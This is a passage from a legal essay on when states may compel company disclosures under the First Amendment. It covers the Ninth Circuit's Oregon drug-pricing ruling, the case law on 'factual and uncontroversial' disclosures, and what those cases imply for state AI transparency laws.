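None of these was enough alone, but together they made the pamphlets commercial speech. The Court added in a footnote that speech can be commercial without having all three features. (Youngs won anyway, because the mailing ban failed the test for restrictions on commercial speech.)

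These factors describe speech a company chooses to make, and they fit compelled reports poorly. A report to a state agency isn't an advertisement. The company writes it to avoid a fine, not to sell anything, and mentions a product only because the law requires it. If courts applied the factors strictly, almost no compelled report would qualify as commercial speech.

Judge Lucy Koh, who wrote the majority opinion in *Stolfi*, showed that a strict reading of *Bolger* could produce odd results. If Oregon had made drug companies announce their price increases in television commercials, the announcements would probably count as commercial speech, and courts would review the law more leniently. A milder requirement to file the same facts once a year with a state agency would face a stricter test, even though companies would surely prefer it.

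### What Oregon made drug companies report

Oregon's Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act of 2018, or HB 4005, applies when a drug costs at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment, and its list price rose by 10 percent or more over the previous calendar year. (Similar duties for expensive new drugs were not part of the appeal.) The manufacturer must then tell the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services:

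- the drug's name, its price and the percentage increase;
- its price at launch and the yearly increases over the past five years;
- how long it has been on the market, and the name of any generic version;
- the ten highest prices anyone paid for it outside the United States in the previous year;
- the sales revenue and profit from it in that year;
- what it costs to make, market, distribute and continue to study;
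- how much of the research and development cost came from public funds;
- the factors that contributed to the price increase;
- anything else the manufacturer considers relevant, with supporting documents.

The department's rules went further on the price factors, requiring a "narrative description and explanation" of every major financial and nonfinancial factor behind both the decision to raise the price and the size of the increase. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $10,000 a day.

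The department posts the reports on its website. It withholds trade secrets unless it decides the public interest requires publishing them. By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets. The department had not published any of them when the court ruled in August 2025.

The drug industry's trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), sued in December 2019. In 2024 Judge Michael Mosman, of the federal trial court in Oregon, ruled in its favor. He accepted that the reports were commercial speech but refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the law made companies justify themselves on a controversial subject. He then applied intermediate scrutiny and found that Oregon had no evidence the reports would lower drug prices. PhRMA had argued only against the duty to explain price increases, but Mosman declared the whole list unconstitutional.

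### The approach Koh preferred but did not adopt

Koh spent much of her opinion on a more radical approach. She distinguished laws that make a company address its customers from laws that make it report to the government, even when the government then publishes the report. For reports to the government, she would have reserved strict scrutiny mainly for laws that force a company to make a political or ideological statement. A court could then usually decide the case without deciding whether the report is commercial speech.

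She had some support in other appeals courts. The Eighth Circuit had rejected a compelled-speech challenge to a federal tax form on large cash payments, and the D.C. Circuit had let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) demand information from investment managers who wanted to keep their holdings confidential. She also relied on the suggestion in *Riley* that a state could publish fundraisers' financial forms itself.

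PhRMA wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny to every required report except those that count as commercial speech. Koh thought this would endanger many ordinary reporting requirements. Her best example was Form 990, the annual return in which American charities describe their mission, finances and highest-paid staff. The public can read these returns, and a charity's account of its mission is hardly commercial speech, so the form would probably face strict scrutiny under PhRMA's rule.

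She did not adopt her preferred approach, because *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an earlier Ninth Circuit decision on reports about how social media companies moderate content, might not have allowed it. She found that Oregon won either way, so her discussion of the approach is dicta, meaning that the result did not depend on it. Well-reasoned dicta can still bind later Ninth Circuit panels, and Judge Carlos Bea rebutted hers at length in his dissent. He argued that the cases from other circuits involved confidential submissions or basic tax enforcement, and that states would use the approach as a loophole, replacing duties to inform the public directly with duties to report to an agency that then informs the public.

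### Why the price reports were commercial

Koh decided the case on narrower grounds. She treated the *Bolger* factors as a starting point and turned to earlier Ninth Circuit decisions on compelled notices. One concerned San Francisco landlords, who had to give tenants the contact details of tenants' rights groups before negotiating a buyout. Another, *CTIA*, concerned the notices about radiation guidelines that cellphone shops had to give customers. None of these notices proposed a sale, but the court had treated them as commercial because they gave people information about a transaction they were making or might make.

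Oregon's reports did the same for drug buyers. They contained what Koh called "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market, and the legislature had said it wanted buyers to use this information to negotiate discounts. She added that the information had no "independent expressive meaning" outside the drug trade. For example, a manufacturer's distribution costs are of little interest apart from the product.

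The duty to explain a price increase was harder to fit into this account. PhRMA called the explanations opinions. Koh replied that a company states a historical fact when it lists the factors it considered, and that businesses volunteer such explanations all the time. She cited a restaurant menu with a surcharge attributed to the cost of eggs. Oregon's lawyer had also told the judges that a list as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough. A company was free to blame someone else for high prices in its report.

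PhRMA also objected that the reports exposed internal decisions, but Koh pointed out that public companies already have to explain in SEC filings how they set their executives' pay. The political argument over drug prices didn't make the reports noncommercial either, since the Supreme Court has long held that an advertisement linking a product to a public debate is still commercial speech.

### How the law passed intermediate scrutiny

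After classifying the reports as commercial speech, Koh did not choose between *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*, because the law passed even the stricter *Central Hudson* test. She therefore did not decide whether a company's reasons for its prices are "purely factual and uncontroversial," the issue on which Oregon had lost before Mosman. In a footnote, she acknowledged that a disclosure's closeness to internal strategy might count against *Zauderer* review. A state defending an AI law can cite *Stolfi* to show that product reports are commercial speech, but not to show that they qualify for the more lenient *Zauderer* test.

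Koh accepted that satisfying consumer curiosity is generally not a sufficient state interest on its own. But Oregon had a more specific interest in helping buyers who bargain badly because they know far less than sellers. The state is one of those buyers. In 2022 its health agency paid over $1.3 billion for medicines for people in the state's Medicaid and children's health programs.

Koh thought Mosman had been wrong to demand proof of lower prices, because Oregon had never claimed that the reports alone would lower them. Oregon wanted to inform buyers and give them leverage, and she called it common sense that publishing prices and costs would do that. In a footnote she mentioned Vermont, where the number of drugs whose price increases triggered reporting fell by 79 percent in the four years after a similar law. That drop is at most suggestive, because other things may have slowed drug prices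 in those years, and a company can avoid being counted by keeping each increase just below the threshold.

PhRMA barely argued that the law burdened more speech than necessary. It did not propose a shorter list, and complained only that Oregon had singled out manufacturers from the other companies in the supply chain. Koh answered that a state may address a problem one part at a time. It also helped Oregon that the state did the publishing, so manufacturers did not have to put anything in their own advertising.

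The reasoning about common sense is the most vulnerable part of the opinion. It is open to Kavanaugh's objection in the meat-label case that a wish to inform buyers would justify every disclosure law. The strength of that objection depends largely on how seriously a court takes the requirement that the state have a reason for informing buyers beyond satisfying their curiosity.

### Judge Bea's dissent

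Bea did not object to the whole list. He thought Oregon could probably require five of its twelve items under *Zauderer*:

- the drug's name, price and latest increase;
- its time on the market;
- its sales revenue;
- its launch price and recent price history;
- the highest prices abroad.

He called these general marketing information. He treated the rest, including costs, profit, generic competitors and the reasons for the increase, as a demand for the company's pricing strategy. In his view, disclosing that strategy was not commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied, and Oregon had not tried to meet it. He would have sent the case back for Mosman to decide whether the valid items could stand without the others.

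Bea argued that someone buying a Ford pickup expects the dealer to tell them the price, but not Ford's internal estimates of what its competitors will charge or its tariff forecasts. He also did not trust the assurance that three short phrases would satisfy the state, because Oregon had said they would be enough only if they really explained the price increase. A company that raised its price because it expected tariffs to hurt its foreign competitors would therefore have to publish that prediction.

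Bea would resolve the puzzle about television commercials by looking at the content of the speech and ignoring its format. Under that test, a price increase is commercial speech because it is a term of sale, whether it appears in a television commercial or a government filing. The reasoning behind the price is not a term of sale in either place.

He also doubted that judges could declare drug prices less political than online speech. In a September 2024 Gallup poll, 47 percent of respondents called lower drug costs the most important issue for their vote or among the most important. He thought the majority had in effect overruled *X Corp.*, which a three-judge panel has no power to do.

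Bea is most persuasive about the narrative explanations, because a duty to give every major nonfinancial reason for a decision can cover judgments that a company has never put in writing. The distinctions he draws among the other required disclosures are harder to defend. He treats revenue as a plain commercial fact but profit as a strategic secret, and the reason for the difference is not obvious. He did not count the names of generic competitors as commercial speech because sellers don't usually tell buyers about cheaper alternatives. Sellers don't usually volunteer health warnings either, and courts treat those as commercial speech, though Bea called product warnings a limited exception.

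Even so, all three judges accepted that a state can probably require a company to report basic facts about a product it sells. They disagreed about how much more a state can require.

### The case at the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and on February 20, 2026, PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take it. The case is now *PhRMA v. O'Day* (No. 25-1018) because Sean O'Day replaced Andrew Stolfi as director of the Oregon department. PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* presents two questions. One is whether a required report gets intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, so long as the state wants to correct "information asymmetries" about specific products. The other, under the Takings Clause, is whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret.

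The Supreme Court often takes a case because the appeals courts disagree, so PhRMA argued that other circuits apply the *Bolger* factors and that the Ninth Circuit had discarded them. Its examples are not very close to its own case. Several involved articles or advertisements that people had chosen to publish. One, from the Fourth Circuit, involved a nonprofit pregnancy center that had to put up a sign in its waiting room. PhRMA has a better case on intermediate scrutiny. It relies on a 1996 Second Circuit decision that consumers' desire to know was not enough to let Vermont require a label on milk from hormone-treated cows.

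PhRMA also invited the Court to consider giving commercial speech the same protection as other speech, an idea Justice Thomas has favored. That change would put many laws besides Oregon's in doubt.

Oregon at first waived its right to respond. The U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026), shows that xAI filed its supporting brief on March 26 and that the Court asked Oregon for a response four days later. The Oregon Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* presents the ruling as a routine application of settled law to one unusual market. It argues that PhRMA chose a facial challenge, which would force the justices to define the limits of commercial speech without concrete facts. It adds that even Mosman, who ruled for PhRMA, had classified the reports as commercial.

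Parts of the Oregon Attorney General's brief make the ruling look narrower than it is. The Attorney General argued that Koh upheld the law because of empirical evidence, but she relied on common sense and left the Vermont figures in a footnote. The Attorney General also told the justices that the ruling has "no meaningful relation" to the AI regulations that xAI feared. But a federal trial court in California had already relied on *Stolfi* in March 2026, when it denied xAI's request to suspend AB 2013.

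PhRMA filed its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) on June 2. On June 22 the Court asked for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, read the request as a sign that the justices are considering taking the case, and noted that they make only about a dozen such requests a term. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that wants PhRMA to win, but the inference is fair.

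It is hard to guess which side the federal government would favor. President Trump's executive order told officials to look for state AI disclosure laws that might violate the First Amendment. But federal agencies collect and publish many compulsory reports, and a broad victory for PhRMA could expose some of them to legal challenge.

The justices may also be less inclined to hear the case because Oregon has changed its rules. In 2025, while the appeal was pending, the department made the narrative explanation voluntary. Bea mentioned the change in a footnote and thought it made no difference, because the statute still requires companies to report the factors behind an increase. But the narrative was the most intrusive part of the scheme, and the petition still quotes the 2019 rule that required it.

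The Court made its request to the Solicitor General without deciding whether to hear the case, and the petition was still pending in July 2026. If the justices decline to hear it, the ruling will stay in force, but that will not mean they endorse it.

### Does the ruling have a limiting principle?

In its supporting brief, xAI agrees with Bea that the majority's reasoning has no clear limit. Shoppers would like to know why Rolex charges what it does, whether Apple's suppliers obey labor laws, how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work, and whether a carmaker privately thinks a competitor's SUV is better than its own. The company argues that the majority's test is circular because it treats any fact that might affect a purchase as connected to a transaction, and any fact connected to a transaction as improving the flow of commercial information.

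xAI overstates the holding when it tells the justices that disclosures about a company's products are now always commercial speech. Koh confined her analysis to the facts and said that the limit was the close tie between the reports and drug sales. Her reasons for finding such a tie exclude some of xAI's examples. The hours that bankers work describe a workplace more than a product. A carmaker's private view of a competitor's SUV is a judgment, which is different from a record of what the company did. Rolex's reasons for its prices, though, look very much like what Oregon demanded, and the labor practices of Apple's suppliers could go either way.

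Commercial speech must also pass at least one further test. Oregon could cite a public budget and buyers who negotiate as its interests, but a state that wanted information about Rolex would struggle to find a similar interest. Koh's reasoning therefore has limits, but they are soft. A judge who accepted any gap between what buyers and sellers know as sufficient could uphold almost any product disclosure requirement.

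Demands for information about a model that an AI developer sells are the easiest to classify. The model's price, release date and supported languages are close to the facts that even Bea would have let Oregon require. Facts about how the developer made the model, such as the sources of its training data, are less closely tied to the sale. Koh accepted a duty to report manufacturing costs, which also concern production, but costs bear on price more directly than datasets do. A developer that gives its model away can also argue that a required report about it is not commercial speech, since Koh wrote about products "available for purchase."

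If a state asked why a developer released a model after a worrying test result, a short list of the factors the company considered might count as historical fact under Koh's reasoning, as the reasons for a price increase did. Bea would probably call the list strategy. If the state instead asked whether the model threatens democracy, or what the company regards as misinformation, the answer would be an opinion on a political subject. Koh agreed that strict scrutiny applies to laws that compel such opinions.

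Koh's holding on commercial speech is least useful to a state that wants to know about models that are not on the market. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Some of those models may have no buyers, and the summaries are not meant to help anyone negotiate a purchase. To avoid strict scrutiny, California would probably have to persuade a court to adopt the approach to government reports that Koh preferred but did not rule on.

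## When is a required disclosure factual and uncontroversial?

Even when a court treats a required statement as commercial speech, the state must show that the statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial" to get the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Supreme Court has never defined either word, and Judge Koh did not need to in *Stolfi*. Other courts have had to interpret them in cases about cellphones, weedkiller, cigarettes and library books, and they have disagreed.

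Companies usually object to government-written disclosures as misleading or alarmist, but when they have to write their own, they object that the question calls for an opinion. California, New York and Illinois let AI developers write their own disclosures, so the cases about opinions are the closer precedents. The cases about government-written wording would matter more if a state required a warning label on a chatbot.

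### Can a true statement fail to be factual?

In 2015 Berkeley, California, required cellphone shops to give every customer a notice written by the city. The notice said that federal guidelines limit radiation from phones and that customers who carried a connected phone in a pocket or bra "may exceed the federal guidelines." It also referred them to the phone's manual. Shops could add their own text to the page if they kept it distinct from the city's.

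The notice was based on rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets the exposure limits and requires manufacturers to describe safe distances in their manuals. Apple's manual for the iPhone 3G contained much the same warning. But the notice left out that the FCC set its limits about 50 times below the level at which heating harmed laboratory animals, and that the FCC has said exceeding them is not necessarily unsafe.

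In *CTIA-The Wireless Ass'n v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled against CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, which had sought a preliminary injunction against Berkeley's required notice. Two of the three judges read the notice one sentence at a time and found each sentence literally true. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, objected that customers don't read that way. She thought they would naturally take the notice as a whole to mean that carrying a phone in your pocket is unsafe, and that Berkeley had not tried to prove this.

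CTIA then asked the Supreme Court whether an accurate statement is enough when the disclosure as a whole is potentially misleading. The Court declined to hear the case in December 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *CTIA* (2019). The trial court later ruled for the industry and against Berkeley's ordinance, holding that federal radiation rules preempted the notice, according to the order in Leagle's *CTIA*.

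Four years after *CTIA*, another Ninth Circuit panel read a warning much as Friedland had. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals the state lists as carcinogens. In 2017 the state listed glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, because the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified it as probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency and regulators in several other countries thought it unlikely to cause cancer. Businesses could word the warning themselves, but the state's standard text, which protected them from lawsuits, called glyphosate "known to the State of California to cause cancer."

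In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the panel held, 2–1, that the warning that a chemical was "known" to cause cancer was not purely factual. One agency's classification was enough to make a chemical "known" to cause cancer under the statute, but an ordinary reader would think scientists had established the danger. California had also drafted a longer warning that reported the international agency's finding and the American agency's disagreement. Each clause was accurate, but the majority rejected this version too, because the warning as a whole still implied a danger that the evidence did not establish.

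The results of the two cases are easier to reconcile than the methods. Berkeley's warning repeated a limit that the responsible regulator had set, while California's implied a scientific finding that most regulators had rejected. But a court that reads a warning sentence by sentence will approve some that a court judging the overall impression would reject, and both decisions remain binding in California. The rejection of the longer glyphosate warning should worry states more than the rejection of the short one, because it shows that a warning can fail even when it includes the other side's view.

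### Facts that frighten people

Two appeals courts reviewed graphic warnings on cigarette packs and disagreed about whether it matters if a factual disclosure is upsetting. In 2009, Congress wrote the text of the warnings, told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to choose color pictures to go with it, and required the warnings to fill the top half of the front and back of every pack.

The FDA's first set of nine pictures included a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat, a corpse with staples in its chest, and a woman in tears. Each carried the number of a quit-smoking hotline. In *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit held, 2–1, that the pictures were not purely factual. The majority thought the FDA had chosen them to shock smokers into quitting and that some, like the crying woman, conveyed no information about smoking. It applied *Central Hudson* and ruled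 against the FDA because the agency lacked evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking.

The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven new pairs of text and picture. It dropped the telephone number and used realistic illustrations of particular diseases. One pair shows a woman with a large tumor on her neck and states that smoking causes head and neck cancer. A unanimous Fifth Circuit panel upheld the warnings against the First Amendment challenge in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2024). Judge Jerry Smith wrote that a picture does not stop being factual because it provokes a strong reaction. The manufacturers complained that the illustrations showed unusually severe cases, but the court was satisfied that they showed real effects of smoking. (In January 2025 a trial judge suspended the rule again, on statutory grounds that had nothing to do with speech.)

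The courts disagreed partly because the pictures differed. The picture of a crying woman meant nothing without a caption, whereas the picture of a tumor illustrates the sentence beside it. The D.C. Circuit also counted the FDA's wish to discourage smoking against the agency, while the Fifth Circuit cared mainly about whether the warnings were accurate. I think most readers would agree that the Fifth Circuit's approach is better, at least for health warnings, because any accurate description of lung cancer is frightening.

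### When the company has to make a judgment

A 2023 Texas law required booksellers to label school library books themselves, rather than repeat a statement written by the state. A company that sold books to public schools had to rate each one as "sexually explicit," "sexually relevant" or neither, including books it had already sold that schools were still using. The state's education agency could overrule a rating, and a bookseller that refused to adopt the agency's version could no longer sell to public schools.

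Texas compared the sexual-content ratings it required from booksellers to nutrition labels. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit unanimously rejected the comparison and kept the requirement blocked. To rate a novel, a bookseller had to weigh how explicit a passage was, how much of the book dealt with sex, and whether the material would offend people under community standards. Unlike calorie counts, these ratings depended on judgment, so two careful booksellers could disagree about the same novel without either making a factual mistake.

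The same circuit decided *Book People* and the second cigarette case within about two months of each other. It treated a gruesome picture of a tumor as factual because the picture illustrated a medical finding, but treated a mild label on a novel as non-factual because the label expressed an evaluation. A state that made developers grade their models as "dangerous" or "safe" on a state scale would face the same objection as the label in *Book People*. A requirement to disclose which grade, if any, a developer had already given its model under its own system would be easier to defend, because the developer would be reporting something that happened.

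### Three meanings of "controversial"

Courts use "controversial" in at least three ways:

- The topic is contested, as abortion is.
- The fact is contested, as the link between glyphosate and cancer is.
- The statement makes the speaker take a side in a public dispute.

New York City once required pregnancy centers to disclose whether they provided abortions or referrals for them. In *Evergreen Association v. City of New York* (2014), the Second Circuit refused to apply *Zauderer* and struck the requirement down. It found the disclosure controversial because centers had to mention services they opposed, which is close to a test of topic. The sentence "This center does not provide abortions" would easily pass a test of fact, since a center knows what it provides. The result under a test of side-taking is less certain. The sentence endorses nothing, but a center might reply that having to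 raise the subject at its front door already concedes something to its opponents.

Justice Thomas's remark about abortion in *NIFLA* supports the test of topic when read alone, but the Ninth Circuit has declined to read it that way. In 2017, in its first ruling on Berkeley's notice, the court took "uncontroversial" to mean factually accurate. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *NIFLA*. It then adopted the test of side-taking. The advocacy group Free Speech For People explained that phone shops did not have to take a side in a political controversy, unlike the clinics in *NIFLA*, which had to advertise abortion.

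Later courts have mixed the tests. In *Wheat Growers*, the Ninth Circuit considered both the scientific dispute and the effect on businesses that disagreed with the warning, and found the glyphosate warning controversial on either basis. Under the Fifth Circuit's cigarette ruling, courts ask whether there is a good-faith dispute about the evidence, and then whether the statement is an integral part of a live political or moral dispute. The second question could make a disclosure's topic relevant again, depending on how broadly courts read "integral."

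Even the Second Circuit no longer treats every mention of abortion as disqualifying a disclosure from *Zauderer* review. *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025) concerned a New York law that bars employers from discriminating over employees' reproductive health decisions. The law required employers, including pregnancy centers, to describe it in their staff handbooks. The court applied *Zauderer* because, although the policy behind the law might be controversial, an employer's duty to obey the law was not.

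The trial-court ruling on Oregon's drug-price reports depended on how the judge defined "uncontroversial." Koh recounts that Judge Mosman did not think the companies' explanations were non-factual in a way that mattered, and objected only that companies had to "justify why they fall on one side" of a controversy. If he had asked only whether the reported facts were in dispute, he would probably have applied the lenient test to Oregon's law.

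The test of topic is the hardest to defend. Employers have to post the minimum wage even though it is politically contested, and a company could make almost any subject controversial by objecting to it loudly enough. The test of fact has the opposite weakness, because "uncontroversial" adds little once a court has found a statement factual. The test of side-taking gives the word a separate meaning, but it is also the easiest of the three to stretch, as a case about the war in Congo showed.

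### A phrase that assigns blame

Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have funded their wars partly by selling minerals. In 2010 Congress required companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products to investigate where the minerals came from and report to the SEC. If a company could not establish that a product had not financed those groups, it had to state, in the report and on its website, that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" Congress wrote the term "DRC conflict free" and defined it in the statute.

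In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down the duty to use the phrase by a 2–1 vote but left the rest of the reporting scheme in place. Judge Raymond Randolph's main reason was that *Zauderer* covers advertising and product labels, not reports to investors. That reasoning would help xAI if other courts followed it, but it fits poorly with the Ninth Circuit's approach in *Stolfi*. Randolph added that the phrase was not factual and uncontroversial even if *Zauderer* applied. In his view, "conflict free" was a metaphor for moral responsibility, and the rule forced manufacturers to tell customers that their goods were ethically tainted.

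Judge Sri Srinivasan, dissenting, pointed out that the phrase had a precise legal meaning and that a company could print the definition next to it. Both judges described the phrase accurately. A lawyer can find its definition in the statute, but a shopper who sees it on a website will read it as an accusation.

Congress could have avoided much of the trouble by asking companies to write, "We could not determine whether the tin in this product came from mines that finance armed groups." That sentence discloses the same facts, but a manufacturer would have a much weaker claim that it was being made to confess wrongdoing. Many phrases used about AI invite the same objection, such as "stolen data," "unsafe model" and "biased system." If a state requires one of them in a disclosure, defining it in the statute may not be enough to overcome that objection.

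### Reports about social media policies

The closest precedents for laws about AI models concern how social media companies moderate what people post. California's AB 587 of 2022 applied to companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Twice a year they had to tell the Attorney General whether their terms of service defined six categories of content, and if so how:

- hate speech or racism;
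- extremism or radicalization;
- disinformation or misinformation;
- harassment;
- foreign political interference;
- distribution of controlled substances.

Companies also had to describe any policies on those categories and report how many posts they had flagged in each, what action they took, how many people saw the posts, and how often users appealed successfully. A material omission could cost $15,000 per violation per day. The state did not require companies to adopt any category, and a company that had not defined one could say so.

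The trial judge, William Shubb, thought this was enough to make the reports factual and uncontroversial. Companies only had to identify policies they already had, and a report does not become controversial because its subject is. Three appellate judges unanimously disagreed. Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, held that the reports on the six categories were probably not commercial speech at all, so California had to satisfy strict scrutiny and could not. (This was Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit, not the Fifth Circuit's Jerry Smith.)

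His opinion is therefore not strictly a ruling on what "uncontroversial" means, but it reflects the same concern. He accepted that a platform's moderation policies might be commercial speech, but he treated a company's opinions about those policies differently. Answering California's questions could reveal whether a company considers a slogan from a campus protest to be hate speech, or a claim of election fraud to be misinformation. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the passage explaining that the facial challenge succeeded because every company faced the same problem, even one whose report said only that it had chosen not to define a category.

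Smith also suggested a milder law, which would require a company to disclose whether it moderated a category but not to define the category in public. Users would still learn something useful. He did not rule on some duties, including those to submit the terms of service and to explain how automated systems enforce them. Goldman, a law professor who has long criticized such laws, thinks even the duty to post the terms, which X did not challenge on appeal, has serious constitutional defects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions on the six categories.

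New York's Hateful Conduct Law raised the issue in a simpler form. The legislature passed it after a gunman killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 and streamed the attack online. The law requires social media networks to give users a way to report hateful conduct and to publish a policy that covers how they respond to those reports. It defines hateful conduct to include using a network to "vilify" or "humiliate" people because of race, religion, sex and similar characteristics, and the First Amendment protects much of that speech. Eugene Volokh, a law professor with a legal blog, sued with the video sites Rumble and Locals.

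In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit majority found that the law's constitutionality depended on what it required networks to say. If a network could publish whatever policy it had, the duty resembled New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, and it would survive *Zauderer* review. A policy might be controversial, but its existence and contents were plain facts. A network with no formal rules could say that it decided case by case. If a network had to frame its policy around the state's definition of hateful conduct, it would be speaking about a fraught subject in the state's terms, and the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

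The Second Circuit thought the stricter reading of the statute was more natural, but it asked New York's highest court to decide. On June 23, 2026, that court chose the neutral reading by four votes to three. The dissenters objected, with some justification, that the majority's reading removed hateful conduct from the Hateful Conduct Law. Mann and Polster (2026) observe in *A Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law* that a network could now apparently comply by providing a general complaint button and publishing a policy of ignoring complaints. The case is back at the Second Circuit, which has ordered further briefs, and Mann and Polster expect it to lift the injunction.

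### The same report in New York

New York's second law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, looks much more like California's. It also requires companies with $100 million in revenue to report on how they moderate hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and it sets the same maximum fine. X Corp. sued in June 2025. According to the summary of its brief in MLex's *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law* (2025), the company argues that the two laws are identical in every way that matters, and that the Second Circuit had just endorsed the reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

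John Cronan, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed X's suit on August 26, 2026. He applied the lenient test and found the required reports factual and uncontroversial, according to Reuters (*Judge rejects Musk's X lawsuit over New York hate speech law*, in The Jerusalem Post). He wrote that Burger King exercises judgment when it sells more fattening food than Sweetgreen, a salad chain, "but the disclosure of calorie information remains purely factual." X cannot amend its complaint, so its remaining option is to appeal to the Second Circuit.

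Cronan's analogy answers one part of the objection by showing that a description of a policy is not an opinion just because the company used judgment to make the policy. It does not quite answer the other part, that the state chose the headings. The definition of disinformation is much more political than the definition of a calorie, which gives restaurants little to argue about. New York's best reply is that the Stop Hiding Hate Act names its categories but lets companies decide whether and how to define them, whereas the Hateful Conduct Law supplied a definition.

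For now, a company may have to file a report in New York much like the one California cannot demand. X would have a respectable argument on appeal, because an appeals court's decision carries more weight than a trial judge's and the Second Circuit quoted *X Corp. v. Bonta* with approval.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the company had to say | Who chose the words | Result | Main reason |
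|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CTIA* (9th Cir. 2019) | Carrying a phone in a pocket may exceed federal radiation guidelines | City | Upheld at the preliminary stage | Each sentence true; no political side taken |
| *Wheat Growers* (9th Cir. 2023) | Glyphosate is known to the state to cause cancer | State, as a standard text businesses could use | Blocked | Misleading as a whole; science disputed |
| *R.J. Reynolds* (D.C. Cir. 2012) | Cigarette warnings with pictures and a quitting hotline | Congress (text), FDA (pictures) | Struck down | Pictures meant to provoke emotion |
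| *R.J. Reynolds* (5th Cir. 2024) | Cigarette warnings with pictures of particular diseases | FDA, under an act of Congress | Upheld on speech grounds | Accurate, even if upsetting |
| *Book People* (5th Cir. 2024) | A rating of each book's sexual content | Bookseller, on the state's scale; state could overrule | Blocked | A rating is a judgment |
| *NAM v. SEC* (D.C. Cir. 2015) | Product not found to be "DRC conflict free" | Congress | Phrase struck down, other reporting kept | Not advertising; phrase implies moral guilt |
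| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (9th Cir. 2024) | Whether and how the company defines six kinds of content | Company, under the state's headings | Blocked | Reveals opinions on political subjects; not commercial speech |
| *Volokh* (2d Cir. 2025) | The network's policy on user complaints | Company | Neutral duty would pass; final ruling pending | Contents of a policy are facts |
| *X Corp. v. James* (S.D.N.Y. 2026) | How the company moderates hate speech and similar content | Company, under the state's headings | Challenge dismissed | Describing a policy is factual |

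### "Trained on copyrighted books"

If a state requires a developer to say whether it trained a model on copyrighted books, the answer is mostly a matter of fact. The copyright status of an obscure book from 1950 may take some research to determine, but a developer that used recent novels knows they are under copyright. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares California's training-data summary to an ingredient label, and the comparison fits this disclosure well.

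The topic is contested, since authors and developers are fighting in court over whether such training is lawful. The sentence therefore fails a test of topic, but it passes a test of fact unless the parties dispute what was in the dataset. It should also pass the test of side-taking, because a company can use a copyrighted book lawfully, such as under a license, and the sentence does not imply otherwise. A developer might borrow Friedland's argument and say that readers will hear an admission of theft. It can address that concern by adding that it had licenses or that it believes the law allows the training.

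The Ninth Circuit would probably find this disclosure factual and uncontroversial under *CTIA*. The Fifth Circuit might be unsure whether the sentence is an integral part of a live moral dispute. If the state changed the wording to "trained on pirated books," the developer would have a much better case, because it would have to declare its own guilt, like the manufacturers in *NAM v. SEC*.

### "Scored 40% on a bioweapons test"

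A test score is a historical fact, but a reader learns very little from a score of 40 percent alone. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest will score 40 percent on average. If the test instead asks for written solutions to laboratory problems, and trained virologists average 20 percent, then 40 percent is alarming. The score may also rise if the testers give the model better instructions or a search tool.

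*CTIA* favors the state, because the sentence is true and the developer can explain it. *Wheat Growers* favors the developer if readers would naturally conclude that the model is close to being able to help someone build a weapon, and the evidence doesn't support that. The state can protect itself by requiring the name of the test, the test conditions and a human expert's score along with the model's score. The state's case should not suffer much because the information is frightening, at least in the Fifth Circuit.

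The danger of AI models is a controversial topic, but people who disagree about it can still agree on what a model scored on a particular day, and a developer doesn't take a side by reporting the score. The same isn't true if the state dictates a conclusion, such as "This model can help people make biological weapons." Experts could disagree about that in good faith, and a developer that thinks its safeguards work would have to contradict its own view.

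### "Our policy on political bias is ..."

Even though the developer writes every word here, the result could differ between New York and California. Cronan would probably call the answer factual because it reports whether the developer has a policy and what the policy says. In the Ninth Circuit, the developer would cite *X Corp. v. Bonta*. To describe its policy on political bias, it has to reveal what it thinks bias is, and whether a chatbot shows it by calling an election fair or declining to. That looks like an opinion on a political subject, so a court could apply strict scrutiny without deciding whether the disclosure is uncontroversial.

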